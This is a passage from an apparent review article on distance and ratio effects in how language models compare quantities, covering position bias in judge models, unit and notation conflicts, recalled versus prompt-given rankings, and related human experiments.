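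Researchers have studied these effects most closely in models that judge which of two texts is better. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum of a preference and a constant bias. Three models compared 500 pairs of texts in both orders and gave verdicts from −2 to +2. The DeepSeek and Qwen models had a bias of −0.33, towards the second text, and the Nemotron model had a bias of +0.89, towards the first.

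Gondara and colleagues also had the models compare each text with itself. The gap is then zero, so only the bias is left. Nemotron called a tie in 42.3% of these comparisons, compared with 95.8% for DeepSeek and 99.6% for Qwen. DeepSeek and Qwen may still have a small bias, since allowing a model to answer "tie" can hide it.

*BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a constant bias for each of three models, ranging from −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, where negative values mean a preference for the later text. If k were 2, as in the example above, these two biases would flip answers for ratios below about 1.06 and 3.2 respectively. How far the inconsistency extends beyond close pairs therefore depends as much on the bias as on the comparison.

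Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, show how flips depend on the gap. Six models judged which of two school texts was easier to understand, and teachers' judgements provided the true gaps. Gemma-3-12B chose the same text in both orders for 57% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. When it flipped, it favoured the first text 99% of the time, as a constant bias predicts. But the bias can change with the task, so a bias measured on one task may not hold for river lengths. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first text in 97% of its flips on the school texts but in only 3% on a set of student essays.

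The bias term can also stand for cues other than position, such as fame, which offers a simple explanation for one of Lehmann and colleagues' findings. They studied questions where a model's recalled values pointed to one entity and surface cues pointed to the other. In models with 32 billion parameters, the gap between the recalled values was on average 0.79 standard deviations wider when the model followed the values than when it followed the cues. In models with 1 billion parameters, the difference was only about 0.04. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that larger models choose more sensibly between two strategies. But a model that simply adds the two kinds of evidence would show the same pattern without choosing between strategies, because a wide gap outweighs the cues and a narrow one doesn't.

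### Tests that could separate the accounts

The most direct test is to ask the model for each value separately and keep only the pairs for which it recalls both values correctly. Among these pairs, the distance effect should disappear if inaccurate recall causes it, but remain if the comparison itself uses noisy magnitudes.

The test works only if the model compares the same values it gives when asked for them. Suppose its errors are determined by the prompt and s is 0.2. It might state the right lengths but use wrong ones in the comparison, so its accuracy at a ratio of 1.1 could stay at 63% even among the selected pairs. The remaining distance effect would then look like evidence for an analog code, though unstable recall had caused it.

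The results also depend on how researchers define correct recall. If the recalled values only have to be in the right order, many close pairs will qualify by luck. If both values must be nearly exact, most of the remaining entities may be famous ones. How researchers extract the numbers can also make recall look better than it is. When an answer contained several numbers, Lehmann and colleagues took the one closest to the truth, because models sometimes also mentioned a year or gave the value in several units.

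Another test is whether errors are best predicted by the difference between the two numbers, their ratio, or the number of ranks separating them. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* describes the usual method for studying people, a regression that predicts whether each answer is right from the difference or the ratio. The same regression can include ranks. If ranks predict errors better than ratios do, the language model may be storing the order of the numbers but not their values.

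This test is much less useful for separating noisy magnitudes from inaccurate recall. Recalling two river lengths and then comparing them produces a ratio effect if the recalled lengths tend to be off by a constant percentage, and an absolute-difference effect if they tend to be off by a constant number of kilometres. The best predictor therefore indicates how the errors grow with the values, but not whether they arise in recall or in an analog code.

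The estimates can also be very imprecise. Cacioli's 95% confidence interval for Llama's Weber fraction runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Using those limits as s gives a predicted accuracy between 57% and 96% for 100 against 110.

Answer probabilities provide a third test. An analog code suggests that the probability of the correct answer should rise smoothly with the gap between the numbers, even among pairs that the model gets right. An exact comparison of two definite numbers gives no reason for that probability to be lower for close pairs.

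But exact comparisons can also produce graded probabilities if the model is uncertain about which number to recall. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to the Danube being 2,850 km long and 40% to 2,700 km, and is certain that the Euphrates is 2,800 km long. When asked which is longer, it should give "Danube" a probability of 60%, because the Danube is longer only if the first figure is right. If the Danube is instead compared with the Nile, at 6,650 km, the model should be certain, because both figures for the Danube are smaller.

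Confident answers don't rule out an analog code either. Brocai and Becker use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two items' strengths into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−difference)). If the strengths are k times the logarithms of the values, then for two values in a ratio of 1.1, the probability of choosing the larger is 55% when k is 2 and 99% when k is 50, although the underlying scale is continuous in both cases.

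Cacioli found that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct answered with high confidence, but its errors still depended on the ratio between the numbers. The average entropy of its probabilities over the possible answers was 0.077, compared with 0.288 for Llama. Cacioli took Qwen's lower entropy as a sign of nearly exact processing.

The last test uses sets of three entities. If a model assigns each river one fixed value and always picks the river with the larger value, its answers can't form a cycle in which A is longer than B, B is longer than C, and C is longer than A. A cycle would show that the values, or the way the model compares them, change from question to question. If each comparison has its own independent error and s is 0.2, about 20% of triples like 100, 110 and 121 would form a cycle, but almost none like 100, 200 and 400 would. The test should therefore use close values.

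Position bias can create a cycle even when the values are fixed. With k = 2 and b = 0.5, a model always names the first of any two values from 100, 110 and 120. If a researcher asks about 100 and 110, then 110 and 120, then 120 and 100, in those orders, the answers form a cycle. The researcher can prevent this by asking about each pair in both orders and counting the pair as a tie if the answer changes.

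Even if each item has a fixed value, the model can tie A with B and B with C but still place C above A. With the same k and b, for example, 100 ties with 120 and 120 ties with 150, but 150 beats 100. When Brocai and Becker counted flips as ties, they found no strict cycles in any of their six models. Between 3.6% and 29.3% of triples, depending on the model and the set of texts, had two ties and one clear winner.

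The absence of cycles is weaker evidence for fixed values when flips count as ties, because a cycle then requires the model to give the same answer in both orders for all three pairs. Even if the model made new errors on every question, only about 2% of triples like 100, 110 and 121 would form cycles, compared with 20% if flips did not count as ties. If the values are fixed, they could be either recalled numbers or analog magnitudes.

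## Experiments with the values written in the prompt

When both values are in the prompt, a model doesn't need to recall them. If it still makes more errors on close pairs, the cause must be how it reads the values or how it compares them. Reading a value means working out what quantity the text stands for, which is trivial for "47" but takes an extra step for "three dozen".

Misreading a value can produce a distance effect, just as inaccurate recall can. Even if its comparison is exact, a model that reads "three dozen" as 33 instead of 36 will wrongly pick 35 as the larger number, but it will still correctly pick 80.

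Models rarely make mistakes when comparing plain numerals. GPT-3 put almost all its probability on the right answer, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct each scored 99.9% on ordinary digits in Cacioli's test. With so few errors to study, researchers have made the values harder to read by using number words, units of measurement or scientific notation.

### Quantities in different formats

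Cacioli registered the hypotheses, test items and criteria for success before collecting data. The main task had 1,500 pairs of quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", at six ratios from 1.05 to 3.00. The hypothesis counted as supported only if both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct showed a ratio effect. With the registered wording, accuracy was 50% because of position bias, so Cacioli labelled the options A and B and put the question in each model's chat format.

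The models also did several other comparison tasks:

| Task | Example | Llama | Mistral | Ratio effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different formats | "three dozen", "twenty-eight" | 78.5% | 74.8% | Llama only |
| Percentages | "47% of 89", "38% of 112" | 57.9% | 69.0% | Neither |
| Quantities in a short passage | | 90.6% | 86.3% | Both |
| Plain digits | 47, 83 | 99.9% | 50.0% | Neither |
| Durations | "1 year", "200 days" | 47.9% | 47.1% | Neither |
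| Distances in mixed units | | 49.7% | 50.0% | Neither |

On the main task, only Llama showed a ratio effect (p = 0.006). Mistral's errors followed the absolute difference, with an estimated Weber fraction of 0.53, so the registered hypothesis failed. Cacioli suggests that Mistral may try to convert the quantities exactly instead of estimating them. But Mistral showed a ratio effect with quantities in short passages, so its behaviour may depend more on the task than on a fixed way of comparing them.

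Cacioli later added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as an exploratory test. Qwen scored 83.9% on the main task and, like Llama, showed a ratio effect. Its estimated Weber fraction, the proportional difference it needs to tell two quantities apart, was 0.18, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.53.

Mistral's 50.0% on plain digits is hard to interpret because Cacioli also reports that both registered models scored above 97% on the digit comparisons used in an intervention experiment. If both figures are right, Mistral can compare digits, and its failure in the table comes more from the prompt than from a general inability to use numbers.

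### Does one noisy magnitude code fit Llama?

Llama's estimated Weber fraction of 0.20 is within the range that Cacioli gives for people, 0.10 to 0.25. But Cacioli defines the fraction as the relative difference needed "at threshold" without stating what accuracy the threshold requires. If it were 75% correct, as is common in psychology, Llama's raw accuracy would imply a fraction of about 0.05, because Llama was right 75.2% of the time at a ratio of 1.05. The published estimate's correction for position bias may explain some of the difference.

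Weber's law also requires the fraction to be the same for small and large starting numbers. Under the registered criterion, either passing a statistical test of this or having an overall fraction in the human range was enough. Llama's overall fraction was in the human range, so Cacioli did not run the test.

The shape of Llama's accuracy curve is a bigger problem for the analog account. Accuracy rose from 75.2% at the narrowest ratio to 89.2% at the widest, a much shallower rise than the noise formula predicts for a Weber fraction of 0.20. Each ratio had 250 pairs, so an overall score of 78.5% means that accuracy averaged about 77% at the four middle ratios. Cacioli reports that accuracy never fell as the ratio grew, so it was at most 81% at the second-widest ratio. More than half of the rise therefore came between the two widest ratios.

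A noisy code produces nearly the opposite shape. With a standard deviation of 0.2, accuracy would pass 92% by a ratio of 1.5 and gain only a few points after that. Adding occasional guessing doesn't reproduce Llama's curve either. A mixture of 22% guessing and very little noise matches both ends of the curve, but its accuracy would reach 86% by a ratio of 1.10, well above Llama's average in the middle of the range.

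Llama's near-perfect score on digits also suggests that noise doesn't affect all its number comparisons. Provided the digit pairs were as close as the other pairs, a noisy code would have caused many errors on them too. Llama may compare digits exactly and use a rougher method for other formats, or it may compare everything exactly but misread some of the expressions. Superficial cues could also cause errors. For example, Llama might judge "twenty-eight" to be larger than "three dozen" because twenty-eight is larger than three.

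### A logarithmic layout that may not drive the answers

Cacioli also averaged the models' internal states for each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 over five simple sentences, then measured how far apart the states were for every pair of numbers. These distances should follow the difference between the two numbers if the states are laid out linearly, and the log ratio if they are laid out logarithmically. In a logarithmic layout, the states for 10 and 100 should be about as far apart as those for 100 and 1,000.

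The logarithmic pattern fitted better than the linear one in all 16 upper layers examined in both Llama and Mistral. In Llama's best layers, it explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14–32% for the linear pattern. The number of digits explained some of the variation, but much less than the logarithm. Durations and distances also had a compressed layout, as did numbers in Qwen. Other researchers have found different layouts for numbers, depending partly on how they measured them.

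The layout may come from the training text. A system with limited capacity should devote more of it to common values, and Cacioli found that small numbers were much more common than large ones among six million whole numbers from 500,000 web documents. The link between frequency and layout is only a correlation, however, because Cacioli did not train models on text with different number frequencies.

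The layout alone does not predict how well a model compares values. The version of Llama without instruction training had an equally strong logarithmic layout but scored 50% on the main task, apparently because it could not follow the instructions. Mistral had the same kind of layout as Llama but a different pattern of errors.

Both models were at chance on durations and distances, possibly because the pairs mixed units rather than because the models don't use the layout. A model that could compare magnitudes might still have failed to convert years to days. The models' internal states for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were less alike than those for different durations in the same unit, which suggests that conversion was a problem. Cacioli had planned to use a single unit if this happened but did not run that version, arguing that chance performance already showed the models had difficulty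 with these domains.

The interventions give more direct evidence about whether Llama uses the layout. Cacioli shifted Llama's internal states along a direction that corresponds to the logarithm of the number and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. The registered version used plain digits, which made the task so easy for Llama that the shift had little effect. Cacioli then repeated the experiment with 200 prompts in the style of the main task.

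At layer 5, where the logarithmic layout was relatively weak, the shift changed the probability by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as shifts in random directions. Larger shifts had larger effects. At layer 23, where the layout was strongest, the shift had only 1.22 times the effect of a random one. The results table lists the effect at this layer as 0.1 percentage points, while the discussion lists it as 1.1, compared with 0.9 for random directions. The ratio of 1.22 matches the figures in the discussion, but the effect is small either way.

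Cacioli concludes that the early layers take part in the comparison and the late layers probably don't, at least along this direction. The contrast was less clear in Mistral, where the shift had 2.85 times the effect of a random one at an early layer and 2.29 times at a late one. In Llama, the change of 2.8 points is modest, so most of the information behind its answers may lie elsewhere. The probe used to find the direction also had far more weights than numbers to fit, so many other directions would have fitted equally well and might have had a different effect.

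### Lengths and weights with units

Sasaki and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on comparisons such as 110 cm against 1.2 m. The comparisons used metric units, imperial units and mixtures of the two. The numerals ranged from 0.001 to just under 10,000, so a large numeral could appear with a small unit, or a small numeral with a large unit.

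They called the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities the Quantity Margin, and divided 5,000 comparisons evenly into 18 bins by margin. In the two bins closest to zero, the larger quantity was at most 1.58 times the smaller.

In all seven models, accuracy was high when the margin between the two quantities was wide and fell sharply as the margin neared zero. In Qwen3-4B-Base, which Sasaki and colleagues studied most closely, this distance effect also appeared with every set of units, with full unit names or abbreviations, and when the question asked for the smaller quantity. Accuracy was generally lower when a pair mixed metric and imperial units.

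To explain the effect, Sasaki and colleagues split the margin into two parts, one for the numerals and one for the units:

margin = log(r₁/r₂) + log(u₁/u₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numerals, and u₁ and u₂ are the sizes of the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numeral part is log(110/1.2), or 1.96, which favours 110 cm. The unit part is log(0.01/1), or −2, which favours 1.2 m. The sum is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. When the researchers varied the two parts separately, Qwen3-4B-Base made most of its errors where the parts nearly cancelled.

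### How conflicting cues create a distance effect

A model could show this pattern without representing the lengths on a common scale, by using only two cues: which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. If two lengths are almost equal but have different metric units, the one with the smaller unit must have the larger numeral, so the cues always conflict. The cues agree more often when the lengths are very different.

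As an illustration, imagine a model that always names the length with the larger unit and looks at the numerals only if the units are the same. It would say that 1.2 m is longer than 110 cm, which is right, and that 1.2 m is longer than 130 cm, which is wrong. If the units are drawn at random from millimetres, centimetres, metres and kilometres, and the numerals are spread evenly on a log scale from 0.001 to 10,000, the rule gives these results:

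| How many times longer the longer length is | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Barely more than 1 | 69% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 88% |
| 100,000 | 97% |

This model shows a distance effect, although it uses only the order of the units and the order of the numerals. It also has no noise, since it gives the same answer every time. Its curve is more gradual than the sharp drop that Sasaki and colleagues found, so real models must also partly account for how much the numerals and units differ. A model that accounted for both differences perfectly would make no errors.

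Close pairs in the same unit can help show whether the errors come from noisy magnitudes or conflicting cues. If the model converts each length into a noisy magnitude, comparing 5.1 m with 5.2 m should be about as hard as comparing 510 cm with 5.2 m. If the errors come from conflicting cues, the first pair should be easy, because when the units match, the larger numeral always goes with the longer length.

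### Predicting the models' preferences

Sasaki and colleagues tested the cue explanation by predicting how strongly each model preferred one quantity over the other, as measured by the answers' log-probabilities. They fitted regressions, each using a different set of cues, to 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 new ones. They scored the regressions by R², the share of the variation in preferences that a regression explains. R² is negative when the regression does worse than always predicting the average.

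In the simplest cue regression, the only inputs were the signs of the numeral and unit differences, in other words which numeral was larger and which unit was larger. The table shows how it performed for Qwen3-4B-Base on close pairs, those with a margin of no more than 0.2 in either direction:

| Units | R² from the two signs | R² from the true margin |
|---|---|---|
| Metric length | 0.763 | 0.022 |
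| Imperial length | 0.710 | 0.021 |
| Metric mass | 0.723 | 0.016 |
| Metric and imperial mass | 0.635 | 0.010 |
| Metric and imperial length | −0.060 | −0.057 |

For most sets of units, the signs explained a large part of the model's preferences and the true margin explained almost none.

The low scores for the true margin are weaker evidence against exact comparison than they look, because a model that made no mistakes could also produce them. Suppose such a model's preference is always +1 or −1, however large the gap. A straight line fitted to these preferences, with margins spread evenly from −6 to 6, would predict a preference of only 0.05 at a margin of 0.2, so the line would explain about 5% of the variation among close pairs.

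The sign of the true margin would have been a fairer test of exact comparison, but Sasaki and colleagues did not include it among their predictors. The omission matters because using signs instead of sizes improved the other regressions. Over all the metric lengths, the true margin had an R² of 0.690. Using the numeral and unit differences as separate predictors raised it only to 0.712 when their sizes were kept, but to 0.817 when only their signs were used.

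The high scores for the two signs are more informative. For close pairs in different units, which unit is larger barely predicts which quantity is larger, so a model that compared the quantities exactly would not need that cue. The scores may also include close pairs in the same unit, where following the larger numeral is correct. Sasaki and colleagues do not report how much those pairs contributed.

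The signs failed when lengths mixed metric and imperial units, probably because some of these units are almost the same size. A metre is only 1.09 times as long as a yard, but the sign is the same as for a kilometre and a millimetre. Adding the size of the differences, in coarse steps, raised the regression's R² on close pairs from −0.060 to 0.303. The full set of cues, which included the identity of the units, raised it to 0.636.

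### Changing the numeral and unit differences

The regressions show which cues correlate with a model's preferences, but not whether the model uses them. Sasaki and colleagues therefore looked for parts of the model's internal states that corresponded to the numeral difference and the unit difference. They replaced each part with the matching part from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

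For example, the researchers might take a numeral difference of about 2.4 from a comparison of 500 cm with 2 cm, and a unit difference of −3 from a comparison of 3 mm with 3 m. The sum is −0.6, so the model should now name the second quantity, whatever the original prompt contained. The researchers used 20,000 examples to find the relevant parts and 1,000 others to test them.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the answers matched the prediction 88–96% of the time for metric lengths, depending on the layer and the training run, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was strongest at the unit of the second quantity, where the model first has all the information needed for the comparison.

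The researchers tested an alternative in which the model first converts each quantity to a common scale, so that 110 cm and 1.2 m each have a single magnitude. Replacing those magnitudes also changed the answers more often than chance, but less reliably than replacing the numeral and unit differences. Results were similar with other models and units.

This suggests that the model, at least in part, compares numeral with numeral and unit with unit and then combines the results, rather than simply assigning each quantity one magnitude and comparing the two. But the interventions don't show that the combination is crude. Adding the numeral difference to the unit difference gives exactly the true margin, so a model that did this precisely would always be right.

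The internal states also contain a graded signal of the gap. Sasaki and colleagues could read the log margin from a middle layer of Qwen3-4B-Base much more accurately than the absolute difference. Conflicting cues can explain the errors without an analog magnitude for each quantity, but the model may still represent how far apart the two quantities are. The researchers say their results do not identify a unique mechanism.

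### Scientific notation and newer models

A similar problem arises when one number is in scientific notation. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini 92%. Seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 50% and 70%, although a probe fitted to their internal states identified the larger number more than 90% of the time.

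The models did worst on close pairs. When the numbers differed by less than about 7%, the two GPT-4.1 models were right 75–85% of the time and the smaller models were near chance. Giving the models up to five worked examples improved their overall scores, but close pairs remained difficult.

Yuchi and colleagues found that the models compared numbers with 100% accuracy when both were in the same notation. They mention this only briefly and do not say how close the numbers in each pair were. If some were close, the distance effect must come from handling two notations rather than from a general inability to distinguish similar values. The exponent in 5.7 × 10² plays much the same role as a unit, so conflicting cues might also explain the errors on mixed-notation pairs, but the researchers did not test that.

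Yuchi and colleagues also removed most of the errors by training the seven open models on 8,000 similar comparisons, which raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%. The original errors therefore did not come from a fixed limit on how precisely these models could compare numbers.

Models that reason in writing can avoid the problem by converting the values to the same unit. Sasaki and colleagues looked at a few answers from a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. To compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, the model converted the first length to 45.97 mm and chose the second. For 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, its written reasoning included both the conversion and a remark that the second length was only a tiny fraction of a millimetre.

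More recent commercial models still make mistakes with written numbers, at least when the numbers are long. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on basic numerical tasks, including comparison. The length at which accuracy fell below 90% depended on the model and the type of number. Claude could compare much longer decimals than the other two, and GPT-5.4 did well on whole numbers.

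Extended reasoning improved Gemini's accuracy on long numbers from 63% to 85%, averaged over all the tasks, many of which involved arithmetic. On shorter numbers, its accuracy fell from 93% to 86%. For the group of tasks that included comparison, the gain on long numbers was smaller, about 9 percentage points.

Ni also discusses a well-known error in which models say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and attributes it to tokenization, which can separate "11" and "9" from the rest of each number so that the model compares them as whole numbers. This mistake could itself produce a distance effect, because the digits after the decimal point matter only when the whole-number parts are equal. A model that made it would still correctly judge 9.11 to be larger than 3.9. Ni does not report how accuracy varied with the gap between the numbers, so the results do not show whether these newer models make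 more errors on close pairs.

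## Experiments in which the values must be remembered

When a question names two animals or two countries without giving their sizes, a language model must rely on what it learned in training. It can recall a size wrongly, though it has no numeral or unit to misread. Popularity, or how often people write about something, can also mislead it, because large countries tend to appear in more text than small ones.

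### GPT-3 and the sizes of animals

Shaki and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023 on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. They asked the model whether one animal was bigger or smaller than another. The model gives the same probabilities every time it receives the same prompt, so they wrote 240 versions of the question for each pair, combining both orders of the animals, the words "bigger" and "smaller", singular and plural names, and 30 ways of labelling the question and the answer.

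The researchers used three sets of animals. One had six animals with three-letter names, from ant to cow, and another had five with five-letter names, from snail to whale. They chose names of similar frequency for these two sets. They took the third set from Paivio's size ratings: ant, rat, goose, wolf, donkey, bear and whale. In each set, GPT-3's confidence in the correct answer generally rose with the number of ranks between the two animals being compared.

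For the third set, the effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small. The published statistics imply that distance explained about 4% of the variation in confidence. The significance test treated 5,040 answers as separate observations, although they came from only 21 pairs of animals. Only one pair, the ant and the whale, was six ranks apart.

After the researchers made the number-word task less direct, GPT-3 was also more confident about pairs that were further apart in value. But its confidence rose when they added "hundred" to both numbers. A pure ratio effect would not produce this increase, because 300 and 400 have the same ratio as 3 and 4.

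GPT-3 showed no distance effect for the first nine letters of the alphabet and a reversed one for the first nine months, where it was more confident about consecutive months than distant ones. Shaki and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 shows a distance effect for size but not for order. People, by contrast, do show one for letters. If GPT-3 stored every order as a set of noisy ranks, it should have shown the usual effect for both letters and months. Text often lists consecutive months together, so GPT-3 may have learned those pairs directly.

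### Five kinds of fact in 22 models

Russin and colleagues ran a much larger test on 22 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each of five attributes, they ranked 11 items and asked about pairs from the middle seven, so the two items in a question were one to six ranks apart.

| Attribute | Smallest and largest items in the questions | Ratio between neighbours |
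|---|---|---|
| Country population | Singapore, Mexico | 1.62 |
| Country surface area | Japan, Australia | 1.62 |
| Animal body mass | Jaguar, hippopotamus | 1.62 |
| US state population | Oklahoma, Florida | 1.33 |
| City population | Chicago, Mumbai | Varies (equal differences) |

The prompt defined the symbol ">" as, for example, "has a larger population", and the models classified statements such as "Spain > Belgium" as true or false. Each pair appeared once in a true statement and once in a false one, so a model that always answered "true" would score 50%. The models answered without written reasoning.

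The 22 models and five attributes made 110 combinations, and in 82 of them accuracy was higher for items six ranks apart than for items one rank apart. Each combination is weak evidence by itself, because a set of seven items has only one pair six ranks apart. For most attributes, the researchers used two sets, which gave four questions about items six ranks apart and 24 about items one rank apart. For cities, there were only two and 12 questions, respectively.

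With so few questions, a model can appear to show a distance effect by luck. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly at every distance, it will get all four of the most distant questions right about two-thirds of the time, and will score higher on them than on the 24 closest questions about 60% of the time. The observed share was 75%, and many of the models were probably well below 90% on the closest questions, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

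The researchers used a pilot with Qwen3-32B to choose the spacing between items, aiming for near-chance accuracy on neighbours and nearly perfect accuracy on items six ranks apart. This model's distance effect in the main test therefore partly reflects the chosen spacing. The researchers did not use the other models to choose it.

Neighbouring countries in the list differ in population by a factor of 1.62. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is right 63% of the time on these neighbours and 98% of the time on countries six ranks apart. The noise formula fits both figures when s is about 1.0, which would mean that the population the model uses for each country is typically wrong by a factor of nearly three. If the model can state populations more accurately than that, inaccurate recall explains its errors only if the values it uses in comparisons differ from the ones it states. Russin and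 colleagues do not report asking the models for the values, so their results can't show whether inaccurate recall explains the errors.

### Rankings given in the prompt

The same models also compared items they could not have known about. The prompt randomly assigned heights to 11 common first names and listed the ten relations between neighbours, such as "Bob > Mike", in scrambled order. In another version, the items were invented cities ranked by population. The models again had to judge whether a statement about two items was true.

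On this test, accuracy usually fell as the distance grew. Russin and colleagues give two counts of how often this happened, and both have 15 in the numerator:

- 15 of 22 models were less accurate at six ranks apart than at one rank apart. This count includes every model and covers only the rankings given in the prompt.
- 15 of 18 models showed opposite effects on the two tests. This count leaves out four models that did no better than chance on remembered facts. It uses the slope of accuracy across all six distances, and a model counts only if its slope was positive for remembered facts and negative for rankings in the prompt.

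The two groups of 15 may not contain the same models. Both counts are based only on the direction of the effect, so a model with a barely visible slope is treated the same as one with a steep slope.

The researchers explain the reversal with a model that follows the chain of relations from one item towards the other and guesses if it runs out of steps. Its accuracy is

P(correct) = ½ + ½ × P(the chain fits within the available steps)

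In a simplified version, each rank takes one step, and the number of available steps is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. At a distance of two ranks, the chain fits four times out of five, so accuracy is 90%. At five ranks, it fits one time in five, so accuracy is 60%. At six ranks, it never fits, so the model guesses and accuracy is 50%.

In this test, however, the language models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. Russin and colleagues suggest that the fixed number of layers in a model limits how many relations it can link before it answers. They also note that some earlier studies found the usual distance effect for rankings given in a prompt, so the reversal may depend on the task.

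### How much reasoning the models needed

The researchers measured how many tokens of written reasoning the models needed to reach 90% of their best accuracy. For 18 of the 19 models with usable results, rankings in the prompt required more reasoning than remembered facts, and the amount grew with distance.

Two of the 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote out the chains of inferences that this explanation requires. Connecting two items four ranks apart takes three inferences. By 512 tokens, both models had made at least 90% of the necessary inferences at every distance.

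When comparing remembered facts, the models reasoned less as the distance grew. They used fewer tokens for values six ranks apart than for values one rank apart in 61 of the 75 combinations that had an estimate for both. This is the closest parallel in these experiments to people's faster responses on distant pairs.

The token counts depend partly on accuracy, though. If a model's direct answers are already close to its best accuracy, it is counted as needing no reasoning. Direct answers were usually better for distant pairs, so the token counts would tend to be lower for those pairs even if distance had no separate effect on reasoning. None of the 75 combinations include cities, because two questions at the greatest distance were too few to show that a model had beaten chance.

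### Distance effects without magnitudes

Russin and colleagues gave 40 people a similar pair of tests. Participants first learned how a group of aliens ranked seven pictured objects, in 100 training trials with feedback that each compared two neighbours in the ranking. They then compared the same objects from memory. In the other test, they compared new objects using a scrambled row of clues that showed the aliens' preferences between neighbours.

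The statistical models that the researchers fitted to the answers imply the following accuracy for a typical participant:

| Test | One rank apart | Six ranks apart |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 74% | 92% |
| From clues | 94% | 70% |

People therefore showed the same reversal as most of the language models. The reversal was less consistent in individuals, with 22 of the 40 participants showing both effects in the expected direction. Distance affected speed only when participants used the clues. They then took about 5 seconds for neighbours and 15 seconds for the most distant pair. When they answered from memory, they took between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds, and their times did not depend significantly on distance. In Moyer and Landauer's experiment, by contrast, distance clearly affected speed.

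Participants may have done better on distant pairs partly because of the least preferred object. It lost every comparison in training, so they could learn to reject it without placing it on a scale. They did well on every pair that included it, and distant pairs are more likely to include an object from one end of the ranking. This resembles Krajcsi and colleagues' explanation of the distance effect for digits, in which people link certain numbers with "small" or "large". But participants did not do equally well on every pair that included the most preferred object.

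The researchers found the same opposite effects in ten small transformers, the type of network that underlies most language models. The networks first learned to solve ranking problems step by step, then learned one ranking of seven items from comparisons between neighbours. The aliens' preferences gave only an order, so neither the networks nor the people had information about how far apart the items were. A distance effect in memory therefore doesn't require a magnitude for each item.

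### Ranks and ratios in the same test

The facts that the language models remembered had magnitudes, but it is hard to tell whether the models used them. The researchers measured distance in ranks and, for four of the five attributes, kept the ratio between neighbouring values constant. A constant ratio makes the log values evenly spaced, as ranks are, so noisy ranks and noisy log values predict the same results.

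Cities are the exception. Their populations rise by equal differences, so the ratio between neighbouring cities is larger among the smallest cities than among the largest. A model that uses ratios should do better on the smallest neighbouring pair than on the largest, while a model that uses ranks or absolute differences should do equally well on both. With only two questions per pair, a gap in accuracy between the two pairs would be hard to detect.

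The researchers also built 19 other sets of items with different spacing. Items six ranks apart differed by a factor of 2 in the most tightly spaced set and by a factor of 56 in the most widely spaced. The models never saw the experimenter's list when they answered from memory, so it is unlikely that only an item's position in that list matters. If accuracy for items a given number of ranks apart depended on the spacing, that would rule out this possibility.

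A model could instead have stored each country's rank among all the countries in the world. Singapore and Belgium are neighbours in the list, but more than twenty countries have populations between theirs. Wider spacing in the list usually increases both the number of countries between two items and the ratio of their populations, so an effect of spacing would still not show that a model represents how far apart the values are. Researchers would need to test pairs that are close in rank but far apart in population, such as China and the United States. Russin and colleagues used their extra sets to vary how well the models knew an order, not to separate ranks from ratios.

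### When the prompt contradicts memory

What a model remembers can affect its answer even when the prompt contains all the information it needs. Russin and colleagues gave models comparisons between real countries, states, cities or animals, either in their true order or reversed, and told the models to use only those comparisons. Direct answers were more accurate with the true order in 81 of the 110 combinations. The better a model knew the true order, the worse it tended to do when the prompt reversed it.

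Written reasoning usually helped. In 89 combinations, accuracy on the reversed orders was at least 10 percentage points higher with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning than with direct answers. But memory could also interfere with the reasoning. In one example, the prompt reversed the populations of US states, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct connected two chains of relations by writing that Texas was larger than Kansas, which is true but was not in the prompt.

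In a related experiment, 99 people answered questions that each listed eight statements about the weights of nine animals and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. Accuracy increased with distance when the statements followed the real order and decreased with distance when they followed a shuffled order. The median response time was 1.9 seconds with the real order and 10.3 seconds with the shuffled order. When the statements were true, many participants apparently answered from what they already knew. A person or a model may therefore not use relevant information even when it is in the prompt.

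### Popularity and the stages of learning

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, investigated how far language models rely on shortcuts such as choosing the more popular entity as they learn to compare entities. For example, France appears about 211 million times in the training data of OLMo-2, a family of open language models, while Brazil appears about 67 million times. A model that chose the more popular country would name France as the larger, although Brazil has about 15 times its area.

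The researchers used saved copies of OLMo-2 models from different points in training. At each point, they fitted a regression that predicted which entity the model would choose from:

- the log ratio of the number of times the two entities had appeared in the training data so far;
- a constant preference for the first-named or last-named entity;
- the log ratio of the true values.

They measured how much each predictor mattered by removing it and checking how much less often the regression correctly predicted the model's choice. They covered nine kinds of comparison, including countries' areas, people's birth years and films' box-office takings. Each had a version asking for the larger value and one asking for the smaller, making 18 tasks.

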